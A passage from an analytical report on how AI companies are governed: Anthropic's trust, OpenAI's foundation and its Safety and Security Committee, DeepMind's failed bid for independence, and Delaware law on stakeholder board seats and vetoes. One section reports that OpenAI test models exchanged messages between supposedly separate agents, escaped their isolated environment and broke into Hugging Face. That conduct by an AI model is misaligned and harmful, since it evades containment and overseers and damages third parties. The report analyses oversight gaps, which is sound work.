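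Critics now worry more about expertise. None of the four trustees in October was mainly an AI safety researcher, as Christiano had been. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to overseeing AI safety. An earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, similarly criticized the board because at least one director chosen by the trust had no visible focus on extreme risks.

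The trustees' choices make sense if their job is to find independent people who can oversee a very large company. Narasimhan has run a company whose products regulators can refuse to approve, and Bernanke managed a financial crisis. But a director who cannot assess a safety report has to rely on the people who wrote it, most of whom work for the chief executive. The trustees' right to request resources could help if they used it to hire their own technical advisers.

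### After the founders leave

Once the founders' joint company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days in a row, a further 450 days pass before Anthropic takes back their share without paying for it (Libnanews' *Anthropic*). Class E ends at the same time, and ordinary shareholders then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose.

Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its majority even after the founders and employees lost the votes that let them overrule it. Anthropic would divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace all the shareholders' directors at one meeting. According to the filing, if the Class T share passed to someone who did not share the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit.

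The trust will therefore be most secure after the founders have left. Mowshowitz expects them to stay until well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If he is right, the trust will face its most important decisions while the founders and employees can still overrule it.

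## OpenAI's foundation and safety committee, and DeepMind's failed plan

There is no public record of Anthropic's trust opposing the company's leaders. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and four days later agreed to take him back. OpenAI has since restructured on terms agreed with two state attorneys general. Those terms let a committee of its nonprofit parent halt a model's release. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent years negotiating for a more independent structure but did not get one.

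### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a commercial company to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled that company and had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so investors could not vote for directors.

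On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. As a majority, they needed nobody else's consent. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

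The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors therefore had the legal power to dismiss him, but they lacked a successor the staff would accept, a convincing public explanation, and a source of money and computing power other than Microsoft. They could have refused to reinstate him, but the researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

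A veto over a single release is easier to sustain, because staff are less likely to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of a leader they support.

### The terms of the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because they supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". After both attorneys general objected, OpenAI agreed to leave control with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

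The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and Delaware secured largely the same ones:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or most of its assets, or create new shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
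- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction of its own rights.

Both the foundation and the shareholders can remove directors. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an assessment by a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan. The foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. If each share carried one vote and the foundation opposed a dismissal, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining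 votes. The foundation would choose the replacement, so shareholders can remove a director they consider too cautious but cannot install one of their own.

The rule on safety decisions goes further than ordinary PBC law, which tells directors to balance the mission against profit. But the rule does not require directors to be cautious. A director could sincerely believe that an early release serves humanity because it keeps OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. The rule also covers only "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not cover other subjects, such as lobbying, on which profit and the mission might conflict.

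The foundation holds a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worried that this financial interest could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly.

### Where the committee can step in

The committee was originally less independent. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members, and it only made recommendations to the full board. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman left that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

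Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes how it would decide whether to release the model:

1. Staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders appointed by the chief executive or someone he designates.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and needs them during development too.
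3. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive or his designate makes the decision. He can reject the group's advice or act without it.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse it.

The committee comes last in this process, and the framework does not require a release to wait for it. The memorandum goes further by providing for a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company must get approval before each major release or can proceed unless the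 committee objects in time.

The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European rules, still refers readers to the earlier framework for details of how the company makes deployment decisions.

The committee can also block decisions that the framework would allow. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It leaves political manipulation to other policies, but the committee could still halt a model over political manipulation if that counts as a safety issue. The committee could also refuse to let OpenAI relax its safeguards, which the framework permits under certain conditions if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection.

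### What the committee is known to have done

Kolter gave the best evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information before a final review had held a model back many other times. He said the company had not resisted, according to a review of the restructuring by Not For Private Gain (2026).

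This is more than anyone has shown for Anthropic's trust, and the reference to a final review suggests that the committee sees important models before release. But Kolter spoke of requests, and the dates, models and reasons are not public. Some of the delays may have come before the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter. Blocking a model that the company badly wanted to sell would be a much harder test of the committee's power.

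In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the standard for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model at an inconvenient moment, but the company presented the decision as its own, and it is unclear whether the safety committee was involved.

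A failure earlier that summer raised harder questions for the committee. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain set out the warnings that came first:

- In May a team noticed that supposedly separate AI agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
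- On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required.
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's authority also covers safety practices during development, so it could have ordered a halt to the tests if it had known about the warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but has not said what the committee knew beforehand. The special committee at Dow Jones also had a veto, but the veto was of little use when the company told the committee about an editor's resignation only after it had happened.

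OpenAI's rules for the most dangerous models were also incomplete when it needed them. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI expected to update the framework before building such a model, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

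OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing. But the coalition complained that the company was improvising safeguards that should already have been in the framework, and that it had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The committee could have insisted that OpenAI finish the new rules before restarting the run, but there is no public account of whether it considered doing so.

The committee may also lack the staff to follow such decisions closely. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

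The memorandum gives the foundation a way to fix this. The company must lend it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee would also need some advisers of its own.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

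Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation's power to replace the company's directors is held mostly by those directors themselves.

Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only foundation directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The terms bar Kolter from that board because he chairs the safety committee, but they let him attend all its meetings and receive the information its directors get. They also required a second such director within a year. Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, took that seat on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

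The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the restructuring's first year, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Christiano's appointment may still matter more than the number suggests. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he can question a safety report in detail. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

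Christiano and Kolter probably cannot halt a release alone. In September 2024 the committee was Kolter and three directors who now sit on both boards: Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If they are all still members, Christiano is the fifth. If the committee decides by majority, a halt would need three votes, so at least one member of the company's board would have to agree.

Legally, the overlap should matter least for safety decisions, because both boards must consider only the mission when making them. But the same people also approve budgets and prepare for a stock-market listing, and some have other reasons to want OpenAI to grow. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer, and Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots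 on OpenAI's models.

The overlap may make employees and investors more willing to accept a halt, because the directors ordering it would know the business and plainly want it to succeed. The directors of 2023 had little support inside the company, and the staff deserted them. However, directors who know the business and want it to succeed may seldom order a halt.

### Who can enforce the terms

California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Both attorneys general can also act under charity law if the foundation's directors neglect their duties, for instance by allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

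The attorneys general have no veto. The 21 days' notice gives California time to examine a change of control and, if necessary, go to court. The state can hire experts for that review at the foundation's expense. But the notice covers only changes to the structure and headquarters location, so OpenAI does not have to tell the state before releasing a model. On safety, the attorney general relies mainly on regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders.

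California also has an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. The memorandum credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy, and commits it to keeping its headquarters in California. Even so, according to the Los Angeles Times, the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It is unclear how far the lawsuit relies on the memorandum.

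OpenAI's foundation can enforce its own rights against the company, but its directors may not want to do so in court because nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board. Ben & Jerry's independent directors, by contrast, wanted to enforce their contract but had no standing to do so.

Users, employees and the public are not parties to the memorandum and have no right to sue under it. A business harmed by OpenAI's models can seek compensation under ordinary law, but it cannot require the committee to meet or to halt a release. Outside groups can only publish what they find and ask the attorneys general to act.

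### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind's founders tried to secure their independence earlier, by making an ethics board a condition of the London company's sale to Google in 2014. Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, that a signed agreement gave this board control over any AGI DeepMind might create. Google and DeepMind never disclosed the board's members.

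The founders then sought a new structure for the whole laboratory. Parmy Olson described the talks in a May 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders announced a plan to separate from Google and become a "global interest company", their own term, which had no legal meaning.

In the negotiations, DeepMind's founders proposed a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form often used by charities. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, so Google could not have controlled it by owning shares. The founders also wanted people from outside Google on the board. Google's parent company, Alphabet, would have kept paying for the research and received an exclusive licence to the results. In return, it would have accepted limits on their use, including a ban on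 using them for weapons or surveillance. DeepMind registered new companies in 2019, apparently to prepare for the split.

In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the talks had ended without an agreement. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

Google has not explained publicly why it refused, but it had little reason to agree. It already owned DeepMind and was covering its large losses. In 2019 it waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Under the plan, Google would have kept funding DeepMind while giving up control of a technology that was becoming central to its business. The founders could threaten to leave, but they could not take the company, its patents or Google's computers with them.

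OpenAI's foundation was in a stronger position in 2025 than DeepMind had been, because the foundation already controlled the company and two public officials could go to court to stop it from giving that control away. DeepMind had been an ordinary company, and once its shareholders had sold their shares, nobody outside Google had a legal right to object.

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, the two uses that DeepMind's founders had wanted to ban by contract.

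## Legal ways to create stakeholder seats and vetoes in an American company

DeepMind's founders were still asking for outside directors years after they sold the company. Founders of an American company can write the right to appoint such directors into its charter while they still control it. Delaware law permits nearly every mechanism a stakeholder body would want, but it limits what the body's directors can do for the people who chose them.

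### What a charter can contain

The leading case is *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), which concerned the supermarket chain Giant Food. Two families, the Cohens and the Lehrmans, each elected two of its four directors, and in 1949 they created a fifth seat to prevent deadlock. A single $10 share, which paid no dividends, carried the right to fill that seat. One of the Lehrmans later argued that Delaware did not allow a share with a vote but no real stake in the company. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the share because a charter may create stock that carries only votes. Anthropic's Class T stock depends on the same rule.

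The tie-breaker proved less neutral than planned. The share went to Joseph Danzansky, the company's lawyer, who used it to elect himself to the board. The board had no deadlocks for 14 years. Then in October 1964 it made Danzansky president by three votes to two, with both Lehrman directors against, so he must have voted for himself. To prevent this, a charter for a stakeholder share could bar the holder and its directors from taking jobs at the company. Giant Food could also buy back the share for $10 if four of the five directors agreed. A stakeholder body would want a clause requiring its consent to any buyback.

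Suppose an AI company with twelve directors issues one Class S share to a trust that represents its stakeholders. Its charter could include these clauses:

| Device | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Seats | The Class S holder elects one-third of the directors, and only that holder may remove them without cause. |
| Extra votes | Each Class S director has two votes on a reserved decision and one on everything else. |
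| Supermajority | A reserved decision needs the votes of three-quarters of the whole board. |
| Consent | The company may not carry out a reserved decision, directly or indirectly, without the Class S holder's written consent. |
| Protection | No amendment, merger or move to another state may change these rights without the same consent. |

The company would not need both extra votes and the three-quarters rule, since either lets four directors block a reserved decision.

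The first clause sets a fraction rather than a number so that the company cannot weaken the trust by enlarging the board. The charter in *Insituform of North America v. Chandler* also used a fraction, letting one class of shares elect two-thirds of the directors.

Giving some directors extra votes may also let them block a decision by staying away from the meeting, without having to explain a vote against it. Under the Delaware Code, when some directors have more than one vote, rules that refer to a proportion of the directors refer to a proportion of the directors' votes. This seems to include the quorum, the attendance needed for a valid meeting. The four Class S directors would hold eight of the sixteen votes on a reserved decision, so the other eight directors could not form a quorum without at least one of them. The charter can set a lower quorum to prevent this.

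Delaware law gives these clauses some protection against amendment. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a class of shares gets its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its powers, preferences or special rights. As the only Class S holder, the trust could block such an amendment. If the charter requires a supermajority for some decision, only the same supermajority can repeal that requirement.

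The class vote does not cover changes to rights that all shareholders have. In 2022 Fox's board proposed a charter amendment that would protect officers from some lawsuits over carelessness. Holders of its non-voting shares said they were losing a right to sue and demanded a separate vote. In 2024 the Delaware courts ruled against them because that right was not special to their class. McCarter & English's *Attributable vs. Incidental Rights*, a law firm's note on the ruling, explains that the protected rights include those the charter expressly gives a class. The trust could therefore stop the company from abolishing its seats, but probably could not stop it from deleting a commitment to safety elsewhere in the charter unless the protection clause also named that commitment.

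The company should also create the share before any fight for control begins. In *Johnston v. Pedersen* (2011), directors had issued preferred stock whose holders could veto changes to the board. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that the directors honestly believed they were helping the company, but found that they had designed the stock to stop other shareholders from replacing them. It refused to enforce the veto. A court could do the same if a board gave a veto to a friendly safety institute while activist investors were trying to remove the directors.

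### Whose interests the directors serve

The trust can choose its directors but cannot tell them how to vote. In *Guilbeau v. Footprint* (Delaware, April 2026), a class of preferred shareholders had the right to appoint a director, and the company later issued new shares that ranked ahead of theirs. The preferred shareholders argued that their agreement implicitly required their director to vote against such deals. Judge Travis Laster disagreed. *Fiduciary Duties* (Jenkins, 2026) summarises the ruling as holding that a director breaches the duty of loyalty by favouring the investors who appointed him over the company and all its shareholders.

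Directors sometimes oppose the people who chose them. In 2010 Air Products, which was trying to buy its rival Airgas, got three of its nominees elected to the Airgas board. The three then joined the other directors in rejecting the bid as too low. The law firm Morris James notes that they acted consistently with Delaware law.

This rule constrains stakeholder directors more than investors' nominees, because all shareholders have some interest in the company's value, while a town beside a data centre may have none. In an ordinary corporation, a director appointed by the town could oppose polluting the river only by arguing that it would eventually hurt the company. Even shareholders cannot make directors consider harm outside the company. An investor in Meta argued that its directors should consider how the company's conduct affected his other holdings, but the Delaware Court of Chancery's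 *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2024) rejected the claim because directors serve shareholders as investors in that company. The town's director would have more room to oppose the pollution in a public benefit corporation (PBC), where directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of other people the company affects.

The trust would be freer than its directors, which is a reason to give the veto to the trust instead. It would have less freedom if it could choose most of the board, because Delaware's conflict-of-interest rules would then treat it as a controlling stockholder, even if it had no money in the company. If a safety institute with that much power sold model testing to the company, for example, the contract would be safe from challenge only if disinterested directors or shareholders approved it under the statute's procedures, or if its terms were fair.

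### What directors may tell the body that chose them

A director who learns of a dangerous test result will want to know whether they may tell the trust. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Laster wrote that when a director serves as a shareholder's representative, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (California Corporate & Securities Law, 2013) pointed out that an earlier Delaware ruling seemed to conflict with this.

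The Court of Chancery took a narrower view in a January 2024 ruling on the gene-sequencing company Illumina. A director linked to the investor Carl Icahn had passed privileged documents to Icahn's funds, which used them to prepare a lawsuit against other directors. The court ruled that he had no right to share them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2024) noted that the court has no "bright-line rule" and allows sharing only in limited situations. Morris James lists two such situations, one where the shareholder has a right to appoint the director, by contract or through its voting power, and one where the director controls the shareholder or owes it fiduciary duties.

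A trust with the Class S share would have a good claim because it has its own right to appoint directors. A union would have a weaker one if its candidate had to be elected by the shareholders as a whole, as Douglas Fraser did at Chrysler. The safest course is to agree in writing beforehand what the directors may share, who may see it and how the recipients must protect it. If the company is listed, the recipients must also not trade on what they learn.

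### Vetoes in a contract

Investors often get vetoes from a contract rather than from the charter. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement requiring its board to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for many decisions. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that the agreement took too much power from the board, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024). The ruling alarmed companies with similar contracts, and the legislature quickly changed the law by adding section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024.

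On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision, but only because the pension fund had sued too late. The fund had three years to sue and took about nine. Delay would not have mattered if the terms had been void from the start, but terms are void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same result (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026, *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*). The court did not decide whether the terms were valid, and it did not address the substance of the new statute (Debevoise, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*).

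New agreements can rely on section 122(18) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*. It lets a company promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take certain actions without the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies", who need not own shares. An AI company could therefore promise an investor not to release a model above a stated danger threshold until a named safety institute agrees. The board can sign such a contract without asking the other shareholders.

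A contract is quicker to arrange than a charter amendment, but it is weaker in two ways. If only the investor has signed it, the investor may be able to waive the promise, and the institute may have no right to sue. Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost most of their case for that reason. To avoid this, the institute could buy one share and sign the contract itself. The contract is also unenforceable where it conflicts with the charter, so a later charter amendment might override it unless the contract forbids that amendment.

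### Stock exchanges and bankruptcy

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq generally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent. An employee does not count as independent, though an outside expert chosen by employees can. A board of twelve needs at least seven independent directors, so if four seats go to employees and one to the chief executive, the other seven directors must all be independent. Employee directors also cannot sit on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. A controlled company, which is how Nasdaq classes Anthropic, can be exempt from the majority rule but not from the audit committee rule.

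Both exchanges also restrict changes that take voting power away from existing public shareholders. A company should therefore create a stakeholder share before it goes public, as Anthropic did with Class T.

Bankruptcy is a greater threat, because a company in Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a bankrupt business, can cancel its old shares, including any that carry a veto, under a court-approved plan. The court must find that the method of choosing the new directors is consistent with the interests of creditors and shareholders and with public policy. Stakeholders could use that requirement to argue for keeping their seats, but creditors taking over the company will probably want to choose the board.

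The court can also let the company sell its main assets without a shareholder vote. If a failed AI company sold its model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned, the seller's charter and any veto in it would not bind the buyer. Only a law, a licence or a contract with the buyer could preserve a veto over a dangerous model after the sale.

A stakeholder body might try to prevent this with a veto over bankruptcy filings. In 2016, a Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to enforce such a veto held by a lender that had received a single ownership unit in Intervention Energy. Two years later, a federal appeals court upheld a veto held by a large shareholder in Franchise Services of North America. The trust would differ from both holders because it would have no large investment to protect and no debt to collect.

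### Who could insist on these terms

Investors have the most experience demanding board seats and vetoes. They could also ask for a stakeholder seat, but would seldom have a financial reason to. A charitable foundation or public pension fund is more likely to ask for one, provided the company needs its money.

State attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI because they supervise charities. They lack this authority over a company that a charity has never controlled, but they could still ask for board changes when settling a lawsuit, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did with Mattel in 1974.

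Government customers could require stakeholder seats and vetoes in their contracts. The Pentagon already requires some foreign-owned contractors to have directors it has approved. But a company can turn down the work, and courts may object if the condition has little to do with the purchase. Several federal courts blocked a 2021 order that required contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19.

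A licence would be harder to refuse, because a company could not operate without it. The United States has no general licence for training or releasing AI models, so lawmakers would first have to create one.

### Why states have limited power over boards

American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to its internal affairs, meaning relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. Anthropic is based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs how it elects directors.

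Whether a veto exists can depend on this rule. In 2005, an investor in Examen, a Delaware company, tried to block a merger. A California law gave each class of shares a separate vote in some out-of-state companies with strong ties to California, and the investor had enough preferred shares to defeat the merger in such a vote. Delaware's Supreme Court held that only Delaware law applied, so the investor had no separate vote.

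In 2018, California again applied its own rules to companies incorporated elsewhere, requiring all listed companies headquartered in the state to have at least one woman on the board. A 2020 law also required directors from under-represented groups. State judges struck down both laws in 2022 because they violated guarantees of equal treatment, not because of the internal-affairs rule. A law requiring employee directors would not raise the same equality problem, but a Delaware company could still argue that the internal-affairs rule prevents California from imposing it.

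If Delaware required stakeholder seats, companies could reincorporate in another state. A Delaware corporation can usually convert into a Texas or Nevada corporation if its board and a majority of the outstanding shares approve, as Tesla did in 2024. According to *Stockholders Agreements* (2026), a post on DealLawyers.com, the first Moelis ruling encouraged such moves, even though it only struck down a founder's contract.

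States have more freedom to regulate what companies do than how they choose directors. California could require an independent review before any company releases a powerful model there, and a company could not avoid that requirement by reincorporating in Texas.

### Bills in Congress

Congress can override state corporate law, and several bills would have done so. Senator Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act of 2018 would have let employees elect a third of the directors of listed companies. Under majority rule, those directors could not have blocked a decision on their own.

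Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, from the same year, went further, but Congress passed neither bill. Companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue would have needed a federal charter, and employees would have elected at least 40% of their directors. Political spending would have required the approval of 75% of the directors and 75% of the shareholders. On a board of twelve, employees would have five seats. The other seven directors could outvote them on most subjects, but any four directors could block political spending, which would need nine votes. The bill would have conflicted with the stock exchanges' rules, which require a majority of independent directors. Five employees and the chief executive would leave at most six independent directors, one short of a majority.

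Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a narrower change to corporate law that would require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. This would give safety a regular place on the board's agenda, but the committee would not give any outside group a seat if shareholders still chose all the directors.

The most ambitious recent proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held 50% of its stock. The president would appoint seven commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and they would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. One commissioner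 would represent labour and another public safety or national security.

The bill would address divided loyalty by requiring the fund's directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the shareholders' expense. Nobody could sue them for doing so, whatever state law or the charter required. The bill would also cover companies that move abroad but keep their management and much of their business in the United States.

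The bill would give the fund half of every class of stock, but it does not reserve a fixed number of board seats, and the fund could not pass a shareholder resolution without other shareholders' votes. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to issue a second Class T share to the government. The trust and the commission would then have equal votes in choosing most of the directors, and the bill has no procedure for breaking a tie.

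The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, warned in *An End to AI Competition?* that companies might compete for the government's favour rather than for customers. It also doubted that the bill's ban on using the fund's votes to coordinate rivals would work, since the fund's directors at every company would have the same goals. This objection applies to private stakeholder bodies too. Federal antitrust law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, so a safety institute could not put the same expert on the boards of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

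Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, but reported support in both parties and the industry for sharing AI profits with the public. That support may not extend to public directors, since Altman's proposal for a 5% government stake included none.

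## Whom stakeholder directors of an AI company would represent

A charter can give a third of the board to a trust for stakeholders, but somebody has to choose the trustees or the directors. An AI company's stakeholders include its employees, its users, workers whose jobs its products change, people whose writing and pictures trained its models, the general public, and governments that must deal with the consequences. A company can send each of its employees a ballot, but nobody can do that for all of humanity, whose benefit Anthropic and OpenAI both name as their purpose.

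### Employees and their shares

Employees are the easiest group to organise. They can vote in a secret ballot, as German employees do, and some of them know about any safety tests the company cut short. A vote limited to the company's own employees would leave out many of the people who label data and rate models' answers, because they often work for outside contractors.

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so the employees who are supposed to check the shareholders are shareholders too. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and holds shares worth $5 million. If delaying a model by six months cuts the share price by 10%, she loses $500,000, more than a year's salary. A German car worker who votes for an employee director has a job and a wage to protect, but seldom has that much money at stake in a product launch.

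*Shared Code*, a set of proposals for AI companies from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, favours giving workers more say. But it warns that employees may not act in the public interest when a small elite stands to gain a great deal. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, when many were about to sell shares. This fits the warning, though loyalty to Sam Altman could also explain the threat.

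Employees sometimes oppose profitable work. Schuett (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, describes how Google workers leaked details of Project Maven, which analysed drone video for the Pentagon, and signed an open letter against it. Google then left the project. But Maven was a tiny part of Google's business, so the protest had very little effect on the value of the workers' shares. Opposing the release of a company's main model would reduce the value of its employees' shares much more.

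A company could require employee directors to sell their shares and take a fixed fee, but the colleagues who elect them would still own shares. Giving each employee one vote would at least stop the employees with the most shares from dominating the election. *Shared Code* praises the biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks for giving employees a class of stock with ten votes a share. Employees with more shares have more votes, so those with the most to gain from fast growth have the most power. Anthropic's employee class partly avoids this problem by tying votes mainly to shares pledged to charity.

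Employee directors would therefore be most useful for reporting what happens inside the company. They would be a weak safeguard if a costly delay depended on their votes alone.

### Users, displaced workers and creators

If a company let its users elect directors with one vote per account, a person could open several accounts and vote several times, while hundreds of staff at a business might share a single vote. Users also tend to want a cheap, capable model that rarely refuses a request. People harmed by the model, such as victims of a cyberattack it helped to carry out, may never have used it and so may have no vote.

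Facebook once let its users vote on its policies and promised to follow the result if more than 30% took part. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reported for the company that 668,872 people had voted on a set of changes and 88% of them wanted to keep the existing policies. The voters were less than 1% of Facebook's billion users, so the vote was only advisory. Facebook adopted the changes, one of which abolished such votes.

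The Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* accused Facebook of designing a vote to fail, apparently one held earlier that year. Facebook had notified only the users who followed its governance page, about 2 million people. For the later vote, Schrage said, Facebook sent emails and put notices in news feeds. It still would have needed about 450 times as many voters to reach the quorum. If an AI company let users elect a director, a small, motivated minority would probably decide the result, and a high quorum would let the company ignore it.

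Workers whose jobs AI may change are harder to identify, and many will not know they belong to this group until their jobs change. Unions could nominate a director for them, but only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so the nominee would mainly know the concerns of unionised trades. That director might also resist products that threaten union members' jobs but make services cheaper for everyone else.

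Some of the creators are easier to identify. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the settlement required a list of the works. Authors' guilds and the societies that collect royalties could use such a list to nominate a director, but millions of people who wrote forum posts or free software have no comparable organisation. A creators' director would probably push for payment and licensing. If creators received a share of revenue, they too would gain from the company's growth.

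### The public and governments

The general public includes people who have never heard of the company, most of whom live outside the United States, and arguably people who are not yet born. Any director representing the public must therefore be chosen by some smaller group.

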